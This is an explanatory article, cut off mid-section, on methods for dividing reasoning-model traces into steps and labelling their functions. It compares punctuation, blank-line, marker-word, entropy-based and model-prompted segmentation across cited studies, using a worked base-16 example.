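# Dividing reasoning traces into steps and classifying what each step does

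## What is a reasoning trace, and why cut it into steps?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to work at length before answering, often by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Like other language models, they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. A typical trace contains restatements of the problem, calculations, doubts about earlier results and fresh attempts, in roughly the order they might appear in a person's rough work.

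Researchers who want to know which parts of a trace affect the answer first divide it into steps, contiguous pieces of text that they treat as single units. Many then give each step a function label, which names what the step does, such as plan generation or self checking. The text does not determine where a step ends or which label fits it, and the analyst's decisions about both affect which steps later appear important.

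### How long traces are, and who can read them

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a publicly downloadable model with 14 billion parameters, as it worked on ten hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence.

The length of a trace depends heavily on the problem. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on several sets of questions and counted each stretch of text between blank lines as a step. The traces averaged 14 steps on grade-school word problems, 95 on MATH problems and 469 on problems from AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. Length also depends on the unit counted. In one experiment in *TRACE* (2026), a work on evaluating reasoning, traces from DeepSeek-R1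 averaged 3,903 tokens and 197 sentences (about 20 tokens a sentence), while traces from QwQ-32B averaged 5,199 tokens and only 40 sentences (about 130 tokens a sentence). Punctuation and layout probably explain more of the gap in sentence length than any difference in the reasoning.

Newer and larger models write much longer traces. *OEIS-Equiv* (Lin and Chen, 2026) tested three of them, at their highest reasoning effort, on proving in the proof language Lean that pairs of programs are equivalent. The median attempt, including the final proof, was 60,800 tokens long for MiniMax-M3, 78,900 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 114,000 for GLM-5.2. Research on steps has mostly used mathematics problems and small open-weight models, with traces at most a tenth as long, so its findings may not apply to these longer traces.

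Researchers prefer open-weight models because the raw reasoning is available to study. Belkhiter and colleagues excluded closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 because these return summaries of their reasoning instead of the raw text. Sometimes people outside the company can see only how many tokens a model used, so they can't cut its reasoning into steps. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports two AIME problems on which Anthropic's Sonnet, at low effort, returned a short final claim while the bill showed 755 and 1,627 output tokens.

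### A short example

Bogdan and colleagues closely examined the problem of finding how many bits (base-2 digits) the base-16 number 66666 has. In the real trace, it took 74 sentences before every completion sampled from the model gave the right answer. The seven-sentence trace below is invented but follows the same course.

> (1) Each base-16 digit takes four bits, so five digits give 20 bits. (2) But let me check by converting to decimal.
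>
> (3) 66666 in base 16 is 419,430. (4) That lies between 2^18 and 2^19, so 19 bits.
>
> (5) Wait, that disagrees with 20. (6) The leading 6 is 110, which needs three bits. (7) The answer is 19.

The correct answer is 19. Each digit adds four bits except the first, which adds three because 6 is 0110 and the leading zero does not count. Converting to decimal gives the same result, since a number from 2^18 (262,144) up to but not including 2^19 (524,288) has 19 binary digits.

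### Between the token and the whole trace

Most single tokens are too small to be useful units for working out what mattered in this trace. The fragments that make up "419,430" do nothing separately that a reader could describe, and neither does the word "so". Bogdan and colleagues chose the sentence partly because it is more coherent than a token and often matches the steps a language model picks out when asked to divide a trace. They avoided paragraphs because a paragraph is more likely to combine several steps, as paragraph 1 of the example does with a wrong calculation and the decision to check it.

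At the other extreme, treating the whole trace as one unit shows only that it ended in 19. It doesn't show that the first sentence is wrong or that the second begins the repair. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in training reward models, which score other models' solutions. A reward model trained only on whether final answers are right or wrong has to infer where a bad solution went wrong, whereas labels on each step give the location directly.

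*Reasoning Jury* (2026) also uses step locations. In its method, several models assess a trace, and they need numbered steps to show where an alleged flaw is. Belkhiter and colleagues wanted to stop models from writing more than they need. They prompted the model for its current best answer after each step, and found that in traces with a correct ending, the model could give the right answer, on average, within the first third of the steps. Verification and statements of a final conclusion became much more common after that point, so a program that recognised those kinds of step as they appeared could cut the trace short.

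### Prefixes, rollouts and value

Many experiments on steps use the same basic procedure. The analyst picks a boundary between two steps and keeps the prefix, which is the prompt plus the trace up to that boundary. The model then continues from the prefix to a final answer. Each continuation is called a rollout. Because the model samples each token from a probability distribution, rollouts from the same prefix differ and sometimes reach different answers.

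Bogdan and colleagues took the sentence in the real trace of the base-16 problem where the model turned to decimal conversion, and had the model write a new sentence in its place many times. They print five of the alternatives, two of which led to the correct answer. One of those two began "Let me try converting the number to decimal first". Another alternative began by writing the first digit as 0110 and led to a wrong answer.

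The value of a prefix is the probability that a rollout from it reaches a chosen answer. Researchers can't read this probability directly off the model, so they run N rollouts, count the k that reach the answer, and estimate the value as k/N. If 100 rollouts start from the prefix that ends after sentence 1 of the example, and 30 finish with 19 and 70 with 20, the estimated value is 0.30 for 19 and 0.70 for 20.

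A value therefore means little unless we know which answer it refers to. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) distinguish two natural choices, the correct answer and the answer that the original trace gave. The first is used to study what helps the model to be right, and the second to study what led it to the answer it gave. In the example, both answers are the same. If the trace had wrongly ended in 20, a sentence that made 20 more likely would have counted as harmful under the first choice and as influential under the second. Du and colleagues mostly use the original trace's answer.

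The count also has sampling error, with a standard error equal to the square root of V(1 − V)/N, where V is the true value and N is the number of rollouts. When V is 0.30, the standard error is about 0.05 with the 100 rollouts per sentence that Bogdan and colleagues drew, and about 0.06 with the 50 per step that Du and colleagues drew. Small differences between neighbouring prefixes may therefore be noise.

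More rollouts would help, but they take more compute, and smaller steps multiply the amount needed. At 100 rollouts per boundary, a trace of 144 sentences requires about 14,400 completions. The same trace with a boundary after every token would require about 420,000. This is a second argument against using tokens as steps, but it is weaker than the argument from meaning, because a researcher with a narrow question can find ways to make the sampling feasible. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) studies single tokens that trigger failure in mathematical reasoning, which a sentence-level analysis would locate only roughly. It kept the sampling feasible by capping each rollout at 1,024 tokens for easy problems and 4,096 for AIME. Tokens are therefore useful for finding exactly where a solution began to fail, even though they are too small for studying what a part of the reasoning contributed.

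### Three separate choices

Analysts who divide a trace into steps choose a unit, which determines where each step begins and ends. Most also choose a set of labels for the roles that steps can play. Ranking steps also requires a measure of importance, a number for how much a step affects the answer or the later text. Published studies combine these choices in different ways. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete a step and record how the probability of the existing later text changes, without using rollouts. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) starts a new segment at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and scores each segment with integrated gradients, a technique that uses a model's internal derivatives to divide credit for a prediction among the parts of its input.

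| Study | Unit | Role labels | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | sentence | eight functions | mainly the change in the distribution of answers when a different sentence takes the step's place |
| Du and colleagues | text between blank lines | functions modelled on earlier work | change in value from before the step to after it |
| Wei and colleagues | text between blank lines, at most 100 per trace | none | change in the probability of later text when the step is missing |
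| *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* | segment opened by a marker word | none | credit for the final answer, by integrated gradients |
| Belkhiter and colleagues | text between blank lines | 13 types | position at which the right answer first becomes available |

Du et al. and Wei et al. both split traces at blank lines, but they could still rank the steps of one trace differently, because a step can strongly affect the sentence after it without changing the final answer. When two studies disagree about which steps matter, the cause may lie in any of the last three columns.

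In practice, a measure that needs a lot of computation can lead researchers to change the unit. Wei and colleagues wanted to test their scores by repeatedly removing steps, and to limit the computation they merged neighbouring steps in any trace with more than 100. A trace with 140 pieces became one with 60 single pieces and 40 pairs, so its steps no longer all followed the same rule. Du and colleagues kept the unit and dropped the longest traces. When they studied a model in its thinking mode, they excluded traces of more than 600 steps, which left 81% of its responses. Their results would miss any pattern found only in very long traces.

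### Where newline steps came from

Researchers were treating lines of text as steps before long traces appeared. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defined a reasoning trace as a newline-separated sequence of steps, the last of which gives the answer. Human annotators marked the first step that contained a major mistake in solutions to grade-school problems, which produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, a little over six per solution.

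Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the idea to competition problems on a much larger scale. Before collecting any labels, they trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line, only to make the steps easy to separate. One solution begins "Let's call the numerator x" and continues on the next line with "So the denominator is 3x-7". Human labellers rated each line as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 ratings on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A reward model trained on these ratings picked out a correct solution from many samples for 78.2% of the test problems, better than a model trained on final answers alone.

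These ratings cover whether a step is correct, but not what role it plays. They also suit solutions that proceed without backtracking. In the main phase of labelling, labellers stopped at the first negative step in a solution. If they had labelled the base-16 example with each paragraph as a step, they would have rejected paragraph 1 for the claim of 20 bits and stopped before reaching the correction. The rejected paragraph also contains the decision to check.

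OpenAI released the dataset, and later researchers adopted both it and its format. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, split the traces of reasoning models at blank lines and cite Lightman and colleagues as their precedent. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a study of 6,000 AIME traces, treats every non-empty line as a segment. Lightman and colleagues could rely on line breaks because they had trained their model to put them between steps, whereas Wei and colleagues cut at blank lines because reasoning models appear to write them unprompted. This makes the rule convenient but does not guarantee that each piece holds one step. Belkhiter and colleagues reviewed the definitions in use, found no consensus on what a reasoning step is, and adopted the blank line because it seemed to be the most common choice.

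## How are boundaries set by punctuation, line breaks, length or marker words?

The simplest way to divide a trace is to apply a fixed rule to its text, such as cutting after a set number of tokens, after each full stop, at each blank line, or before words such as "Wait". These rules take little compute and give the same result every time. However, different rules can divide the same text into very different steps, as the table shows for the seven-sentence base-16 example.

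| Rule | Procedure | Steps | Where the cuts fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | cut after every 15 words | 4 | after "But let me", "2^18" and "110" |
| Sentence | cut after a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark | 7 | between all the sentences |
| Blank line | cut at every blank line | 3 | before sentences 3 and 5 |
| Sentence end and blank line | cut at a blank line only if the text before it ends in one of those marks | 3 | before sentences 3 and 5 |
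| Marker word | cut before "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm" | 2 | before sentence 5 |
| Blank line and common opening word | cut at a blank line only if the next paragraph opens with a word from a list of common openings, here just "Wait" | 2 | before sentence 5 |

The example is tidier than most traces. Every sentence in it ends in a full stop, and it has no code, lists or displayed formulas, which cause many of the failures described below.

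### Fixed windows

In practice, fixed windows are measured in tokens. The table uses words instead because models split text into tokens differently, so a window of 20 tokens covers more text in one model than in another.

The first window of the example ends with "But let me", and a model that continues from there will almost certainly check its result. An importance measure based on rollouts would therefore attribute the decision to check to the first window, although most of it is written in the second. The third window contains the correct result, the remark that it differs from 20, and half of the explanation, so no single function label fits it.

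Unlike the other rules, fixed windows make every step except the last the same length, so a step cannot score higher just because it contains more text. They also work on code and on languages that don't put spaces between words. This makes them a useful comparison for other rules, although the scores depend on the window length.

### Sentences

A sentence splitter that cuts at every full stop splits "3.14" in two. The usual fix is to cut only when a space or line break follows the full stop. This keeps decimals whole, but the splitter still cuts after abbreviations and list numbers. One step in a trace that Bogdan and colleagues studied begins "1. Count the number of 4's in the units place", and this rule would make "1." a separate step. Sentence-splitting libraries include exceptions for such cases, but their developers designed them mainly for ordinary prose.

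Formulas cause the opposite problem, because they often have no full stop. The real trace behind the base-16 example has a run of calculations such as "So, 6×65536=393216", each on its own line without closing punctuation. Bogdan and colleagues number each line separately, so their procedure must have used line breaks or some other cue as well as full stops. Splitting only at full stops would have merged sentences 23 to 33 into one step containing five multiplications, four additions, a short lead-in and the final decimal value.

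When a splitter handles these cases well, splitting by sentence locates a change of direction quite precisely. In the real trace, sentence 12 expresses doubt about the model's answer of 20 bits, sentence 13 is a proposal to convert the number to decimal, and sentence 14 is an agreement to try that. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace, which means the distribution of answers changed most when they replaced that sentence with one of different meaning. If all three sentences had been one step, the result would not have shown whether the doubt or the proposal was responsible.

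Other sentences are too short to mean much on their own. Later in the same trace, "Wait, 66666 in hex." comes just before "Let me convert it step by step again." Together they restart the conversion, but the labelling model classed the first, a fragment, as fact retrieval.

### Blank lines

Belkhiter and colleagues formally define how to divide an output into steps at blank lines, meaning two newline characters in a row. If the output consists of tokens y₁ to yₙ, and blank lines occur at positions r₁, r₂ and so on, then step i consists of the tokens from position rᵢ₋₁ to position rᵢ.

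This definition treats the delimiter as a single token, which can cause a programming error. Some models have one token for a full stop followed by two newlines, another for a question mark followed by two newlines, and so on. A program that searches the list of tokens only for the plain pair of newlines will miss these. Searching the finished text avoids the problem.

The size of the error can be worked out from counts in *Speculative Thinking* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) of which tokens came just before certain words in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces on 500 MATH problems. About 81% of occurrences of "wait" came directly after a blank line. The preceding token combined a full stop with the two newlines in 70% of all occurrences, and was the two newlines alone in under 2%.

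The same counts are the main evidence that blank lines fall where a model may change direction. "Alternatively" followed a blank line 95% of the time, but "hmm" did so only about 30% of the time, so a blank-line rule leaves most uses of "hmm" in the middle of a step. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies on these counts to justify treating each blank line as a decision point. Its text gives the figure for "Wait" as about 90%, but its table has 80.8%, which matches the original counts.

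Even the correct figure supports only part of the argument, because it measures how often "wait" comes after a blank line and is weak evidence of how often a blank line leads to a change of direction. Many blank lines are there for layout. Ling and colleagues' list of the tokens that most often open a step after a blank line includes "Wait" and "Alternatively", but also "The", "So" and "Now", the hyphen that starts a list item, and the code that opens a displayed formula.

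Both groups also tested having a stronger model help at these points. Yang and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model write most of each solution. A 32-billion-parameter model took over for a short stretch whenever the sentence after a blank line contained words of doubt, agreement or verification. Accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 83.2% to 89.4%, and the average output fell from 5,439 to 4,583 tokens. Ling and colleagues had a larger model write only the first token of each step. Those tokens made up 2.9% of the output, and average accuracy rose by 6.2%.

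What a model writes just after a blank line therefore affects how well it performs. But to show that blank lines are better boundaries than other places, researchers would have to give the same help at ordinary sentence ends and find that it worked less well.

### Where blank lines go wrong

*Reasoning Jury* lists several objections to the blank-line rule. A blank line can fall inside code, a multi-line derivation, or a list of cases. Some models also separate steps with a single newline, or use few line breaks.

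In a trace printed in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a list is split across three steps. Step 52 introduces two conditions that must hold, step 53 gives the first, and step 54 gives the second. Most readers would call this one thought, but the extra boundaries were useful because they let Chen and colleagues point out that the model went on to discuss the first condition and omitted the second.

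*Reasoning Jury* cuts at a blank line only when a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark comes before it. This keeps a formula with the text that introduces it when that text ends in a colon, and it keeps a derivation without full stops in one piece. The rule loses few of the boundaries where a model writes "wait". By Yang and colleagues' counts, it would keep at least 76 of the 81 percentage points.

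The stricter rule can also divide steps wrongly. In the list above, the announcement ends in a colon and the first condition ends in a full stop, so the rule would join them and leave the second condition on its own. It would also merge a paragraph that ends in a formula without a full stop with the next paragraph, even if that paragraph began a new idea. The rule does not help with models that use single newlines. The benchmark results in *Reasoning Jury* cannot show how much these failures matter, because the benchmarks supply their own step boundaries.

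### Paragraphs compared with sentences

Chen and colleagues measured how often a paragraph combines several steps. They split traces, mostly from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems, at blank lines and gave each paragraph every label that applied from a set of 17 categories. A language model did most of the labelling. Of the paragraphs, 82.2% had one label, about 16% had two, and about 2% had more.

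They then divided 100 randomly chosen traces into paragraphs and, separately, into sentences. Of the paragraphs, 73.2% had exactly one label, compared with 89.0% of the sentences. The average trace had 111.7 paragraphs and 182.3 sentences, a factor of 1.63. The average paragraph therefore contained fewer than two sentences, so the two rules must have produced identical steps in many places.

Shorter pieces of text have less room for two functions, so almost any rule that makes steps smaller will raise the share with a single label. The higher share for sentences therefore does not by itself make them the better unit. Comparing the drop in mixed steps with the number of steps added is more informative. Multiplying the averages gives about 30 paragraphs per trace with more than one label, against about 20 sentences. Splitting by sentence added about 71 steps per trace and left about 10 fewer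 mixed ones. A study that draws 100 rollouts at each boundary would need about 7,000 extra completions per trace.

Chen and colleagues concluded that paragraphs are a practical compromise, which seems right for counting labels across hundreds of thousands of steps. Splitting by sentence is worth the extra work for finding the exact point where a trace changed direction, as in the base-16 case.

Splitting by sentence rather than by paragraph also changed how common each kind of step appeared to be. The share of deductive reasoning rose by 6.15%, because the splitter broke long derivations into many pieces. The share of information organisation, which means reviewing or restating earlier results, fell by 3.34%. If these figures are percentage points, that fall is nearly as large as the gap in one of the study's main findings, that information organisation was just over four points more common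 in correct traces than in incorrect ones. This does not undermine the finding, since splitting by sentence may lower the share equally in both groups, and Chen and colleagues report that their main patterns stayed broadly the same. But shares of information organisation from paragraph-based and sentence-based studies are not directly comparable.

### Marker words

Another approach splits the trace at words that tend to open a new line of thought, regardless of layout. *Beyond the Last Answer* (Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem, 2025) uses a fixed list of words and phrases, including "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", and starts a new piece, called a subthought, at each match. The marker stays at the beginning of its subthought, so joining the subthoughts restores the original text exactly.

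When a program divides a trace at marker words, the resulting steps depend heavily on which words are on the list. In the invented example, only "Wait" matches, so the first step contains the wrong answer of 20, the decision to check and the correct answer of 19, and the second contains the explanation. If the list also included "But", the program would cut before sentence 2 as well. The three steps would then be the first attempt, the check and the explanation, which is arguably the best division of this trace.

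Cutting at marker words can produce steps of uneven length. When a program cuts the first 74 sentences of the real base-16 trace wherever a sentence opens with "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm", it produces 11 steps, ranging from one sentence to 23. The longest begins in the right place, with the proposal to convert to decimal ("Alternatively, maybe I can calculate"). It then runs through the whole conversion and into the next stage, where the model works out how many bits the decimal number needs, because that stage opens with "Now", which is not one of the three markers. The next cut comes two sentences later, in the middle of the stage, at "Hmm, I don't have a calculator here".

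Two sentences in the same trace begin with "But wait", so the marker "wait" is the second word. A program that looks for the marker only at the start of sentences misses both. A case-insensitive search of the whole trace finds them, but splitting there leaves "But" at the end of the previous step.

Hammoud and colleagues had the model continue from the end of each piece to a final answer, then took the most common answer. Across seven open-weight models, this raised accuracy by up to 13% on the 2024 AIME problems and up to 10% on the 2025 problems. Each set has 30 problems, so the largest gains were about four problems in 2024 and three in 2025. The number of answers depended on the boundaries, so a trace with 40 pieces supplied 40 votes and a trace without markers supplied only one. The gain shows that continuing from intermediate points is useful, but evenly spaced points might have worked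 just as well.

Splitting at marker words can also distort comparisons between correct and incorrect traces. Yang and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" appeared far more often in incorrect responses, especially from smaller models. Those responses were longer, which accounts for some of the difference. If the words are also more frequent relative to length in incorrect traces, this method will divide those traces into shorter steps than correct ones, and any comparison of the two groups will partly reflect step length.

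### Merging paragraphs by their opening words

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, use both layout and wording to set boundaries. They first split each trace at blank lines, then count how often each block's opening, such as its first word, occurs across a large collection of traces. Only frequent openings mark boundaries in the final division. A block with an unusual opening, such as a number or a line of algebra, stays attached to the text before it.

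This corrects the main fault of the blank-line rule, which counted fragments of a derivation as steps. The list of openings also comes from phrases the models tend to use, whereas Hammoud and colleagues fixed theirs in advance. Zhang and colleagues wanted boundaries that would be stable across traces from three families of open-weight models (Qwen3, the distilled DeepSeek models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS), and a list based on one family's output could easily miss the phrases that another uses to change direction.

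However, a common opening doesn't always mark a new thought. "The" and the list hyphen are frequent openings in the list that Ling and colleagues compiled, and a program that treated them as boundaries would restore many of the cuts that the merging was meant to remove. A program that relies on the list can also miss a new thought that starts with a rare opening. In the real base-16 trace, the explanation of the extra bit starts with "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted". If that sentence had begun a paragraph and "Ah" had been too rare to make the list, the program would have merged the explanation into the previous step. Someone still has to decide how frequent an opening must be and which common words to leave out.

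### The same rule on different models

A rule that works well on one model may fail on another. Cochran (2026) found this in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* while repeating an experiment by Zhao, who had sampled several short continuations at each step boundary and measured how much their answers varied. Zhao found that the answer was more likely to be correct when this variation never rose from one step to the next. Cochran preregistered a plan and tested the finding on four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the 1,319 GSM8K test problems (grade-school word problems) and 500 MATH problems.

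The plan divided every solution at blank lines and excluded any problem that yielded fewer than two usable steps, since a trend needs at least two points. The share of problems excluded varied widely.

| Model | GSM8K problems excluded | MATH problems excluded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7% | 0.2% |
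| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 14.0% | 8.6% |

Cochran traced the cause by examining 100 of the Mistral solutions. The prompt had included the instruction "put each reasoning step on its own line". Mistral followed it using single newlines, but the program split only at blank lines, so it often counted a whole solution as one step. Qwen added blank lines, which the instruction didn't require. The blank-line rule excluded 14 of the 100 Mistral solutions, all of which would have had at least two steps if the program had split at every newline.

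The choice of boundary also affected the solutions that survived. The median Mistral solution had 2 steps when cut at blank lines and 8 when cut at every newline. For Qwen, the medians were 7 and 25. A solution with only two or three points has few chances to break a downward trend, which partly explains why 69.3% of Mistral's GSM8K solutions passed the test, compared with 56.3% of Qwen's. The higher pass rate does not by itself show that Mistral reasons more steadily.

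Cochran also limited each solution to eight steps to save computation, and put everything after the seventh boundary into the eighth step. About half of Qwen's solutions to the MATH problems had at least eight steps, and one had 55, so the final step could be a single line in one solution and most of the reasoning in another.

Three of these four models are ordinary chat models, and their solutions were limited to 600 tokens. The one reasoning model lost no problems. The 14% figure is therefore a reason for caution when applying one model's rule to another, but it is probably a poor estimate of how often splitting on blank lines fails for long reasoning traces.

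Zhao's original procedure avoided the exclusions by dividing solutions at labels such as "Step 1:", or at blank lines or sentences when there were no labels. It lost no steps in a run of 300 problems. However, a step may be a numbered stage in one solution and a single sentence in another, and both go into the same average. With any rule, it is worth counting the steps per trace for each model and reading a few dozen divided traces before computing anything from them. In Cochran's case, 100 solutions were enough to find the fault, but the main runs were already complete.

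## Can a model find the boundaries by meaning or by its own uncertainty?

Researchers have tried two alternatives to fixed rules. One is to cut a trace where the model that wrote it was uncertain about the next token, on the theory that the reasoning could have gone another way at those points. The other is to have a language model divide the trace by meaning. Few studies have compared either approach with fixed rules, and most of the evidence comes from solutions much shorter than the traces of reasoning models.

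### Measuring uncertainty at each token

At each position, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w)

The sum runs over all tokens w. If one token is certain, H is zero. Suppose a model is about to begin a sentence and only two opening words are possible:

- "So" 0.98, "But" 0.02: H = −(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02) ≈ 0.10
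- "So" 0.50, "But" 0.50: H = −(0.50 ln 0.50 + 0.50 ln 0.50) ≈ 0.69

A program that splits by entropy cuts wherever H is above some threshold. *Believe Your Model* (2026), which describes a way to check a model's confidence as it reasons, tested a threshold of 0.672, just under the value for an even choice between two words. The steps were far too short, so a minimum step length of 200, presumably in tokens, was also needed. With that minimum, the seven-sentence base-16 example would probably be a single step. In longer traces, many of the boundaries would depend on the minimum.

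A simpler measure is confidence, the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. Confidence and entropy can lead to different cuts. If the model writes "But" in the first line, its confidence is 0.02, low enough to suggest a cut, even though the entropy is low. In the second line, the confidence is 0.50 whichever word the model writes, which is probably too high for a cut, even though the entropy is above 0.672.

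### Cutting at low confidence

In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a model's confidence in each token to divide solutions into steps for training reward models. They sampled many solutions and set the threshold so that 2% of tokens fell below it, which gives about one cut every 50 tokens. Each step ends with a low-confidence token, so it includes the uncertain choice. They based the threshold on a claim, which they credit to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that 2% of human thinking is deep. This is a weak reason to expect 2% to suit mathematical text.

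The cuts rarely fell on line breaks. In the mathematics solutions, newlines made up 2.7% of the low-confidence tokens and conjunctions 29%. Mathematical expressions made up 21%, though they were under 4% of the text. In the programming solutions, 80% of the low-confidence tokens were in comments, and 91% of those were in comments that planned the next lines rather than explained earlier ones. This suggests that the rule finds planning, at least in code. The newline figure is less informative than it looks, because a model may predict a newline with high confidence and the token after it with low confidence.

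Cuts inside mathematical expressions make steps hard to label. If a model were unsure of one digit in "419,430", the step could end at "419,4". That would help to locate an arithmetic slip, but neither half would have a recognisable function. Belkhiter and colleagues rejected entropy-based splitting partly because it often separates equations that belong together. They also point out that the method requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used on text from many closed models.

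To train the reward model, Liu and colleagues ran eight rollouts from the end of each step and marked the step as good if any of them reached the correct answer. They then used the reward model to guide another model's writing. Whenever that model's most likely next token had a probability below the threshold, the reward model chose among the leading candidates. The better of their two reward models, built on Llama, raised the accuracy of a small mathematics model from 77.1% to 79.5% on GSM8K and from 25.0% to 28.6% on 500 MATH problems. Guidance from two earlier reward models raised accuracy on the MATH problems to 27.6% and 27.8% but slightly lowered it on GSM8K. Preparing the new training data cost less than 70% as much as preparing the data for the earlier models.

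These results do not isolate the effect of the boundaries, because the reward models also differed in their training data and base models. Liu and colleagues' other reward model, built on Mistral, reached only 26.8% on the MATH problems, lower than both earlier reward models.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on where to cut. The reward models picked the best of 64 candidate solutions, scoring each one either at its low-confidence tokens or at five random positions. The Llama version's accuracy was 90.5% with low-confidence tokens and 90.2% with random positions, and the Mistral version's was 85.8% and 87.0%. Once the reward model was trained, scoring solutions at low-confidence tokens worked no better than scoring them at random positions.

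### The problem of synonyms

A model can be uncertain about its next word even when the likely options lead to the same reasoning. If "Therefore" replaced "But" in the second line of the entropy example, H would still be 0.69, even though "So" and "Therefore" would probably lead to the same sentence. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, call this the "trap of synonyms" and say it affects all methods that rely on token probabilities alone. Sampling rollouts after each word would show whether the choice mattered, but would usually take too much compute.

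*ETR* (2026) offers some support for this objection. Its method rewards a model during training according to how the model's entropy changes over a trace, and it worked better with entropy averaged over steps divided at blank lines than with the entropy of single tokens. The paper's explanation is that token entropy mostly reflects variation in wording, which fits the result, although the experiment did not measure synonyms directly.

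### Merging segments by their entropy

Ielanskyi and colleagues also distrusted marker words, which reflect how people think about reasoning and may not suit an algorithm. They combined the two approaches. Their aim was to give each part of a trace its own share of the reward during training. This takes extra computation at every boundary, so they wanted few boundaries, at places where the model could plausibly have continued in several ways. Their procedure has four steps:

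1. Split the trace at a generic keyword, such as a newline.
2. Add up the entropies of the tokens in each segment.
3. Merge the two neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy.
4. Repeat until the number of segments falls to a chosen target.

The table applies this to the base-16 example, with invented entropies in brackets. It starts from sentences because the example has only three paragraphs.

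| Stage | Segments | Lowest neighbouring pair |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 (6), 2 (9), 3 (2), 4 (3), 5 (8), 6 (5), 7 (1) | 3 and 4, total 5 |
| After one merge | 1 (6), 2 (9), 3–4 (5), 5 (8), 6 (5), 7 (1) | 6 and 7, total 6 |
| After two merges | 1 (6), 2 (9), 3–4 (5), 5 (8), 6–7 (6) | 3–4 and 5, total 13 |
| After three merges | 1 (6), 2 (9), 3–5 (13), 6–7 (6) | 1 and 2, total 15 |

With a target of five segments, the division is sensible, and the conversion to decimal and "Wait, that disagrees with 20" are separate steps. A target of four merges them into one step, so no boundary marks the change of direction.

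This can happen because the procedure compares the total entropy of segments and ignores how unsure the model was at the boundary. A short sentence may begin with a real choice and then continue predictably. Its total entropy will be low, so the procedure will probably merge it with a neighbour. The procedure tends to even out uncertainty across segments, which suits the training method but does not ensure that each segment holds one thought.

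It also solves only part of the synonym problem. Since the first split uses newlines, a choice between "so" and "therefore" in the middle of a line cannot create a boundary. But the entropy of that choice still counts towards the total, so a passage with many possible wordings is less likely to merge with its neighbours.

The target also affects comparisons between traces. Ielanskyi and colleagues allowed at most 40 segments in one experiment and 120 in another, so long traces have larger steps, as they do under Wei and colleagues' limit of 100. The model Ielanskyi and colleagues trained beat one trained with the standard method on four of five mathematics benchmarks, but they did not test the hybrid against other ways of splitting, so the improvement is not evidence that the hybrid's boundaries are better.

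### Prompting a model to divide the text

A language model can group an equation with the sentence that introduces it, or detect that a new approach has begun without a marker word. Its accuracy depends partly on the instructions.

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, had GPT-5.4 copy out each trace in pieces. Their prompt requires that the pieces, when joined, reproduce the original character for character. GPT-5.4 must keep filler and repetition, and must continue past the first statement of a final answer, because traces often go on to check it. The prompt's only guidance on the size of a step is "Use your judgment".

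They used these steps to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. The number of steps per trace was about the same, but the trained model used about 35% fewer tokens per step in correct responses. They concluded that it had learned to express each step more concisely. That conclusion depends on GPT-5.4 applying the same standard to both sets of traces. If GPT-5.4 tends to divide any solution to a given problem into a similar number of stages, shorter traces will have shorter steps, whatever made the traces shorter. Also counting sentences would have been a useful check.

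*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a much smaller task. A program first cuts the trace into fragments at sentence ends and line breaks. After each fragment, in order, the model generates a single token, which the program uses to either start a new step or continue the current one. The program builds the steps from the original text, so the model cannot change any words. The model also cannot place a boundary inside a fragment.

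Their prompt defines a step as a "single, self-contained logical unit", such as stating an assumption, restating the problem, doing a calculation, applying a theorem or drawing a conclusion. A block of code counts as one step. Each sentence is usually its own step, and sentences may share a step only if they form an inseparable operation or thought. The model should add a boundary when in doubt. These instructions favour small steps and would probably keep most of the seven sentences in the base-16 example separate.

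### Training a model to mark its own steps

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, trained models to mark the boundaries as they write. They wanted each step, which they call a chunk, to make sense on its own, so that another model could judge it. They give three criteria:

- **Unified purpose:** the chunk has one clear objective, such as setting up an equation, carrying out a self-contained calculation or stating a conclusion.
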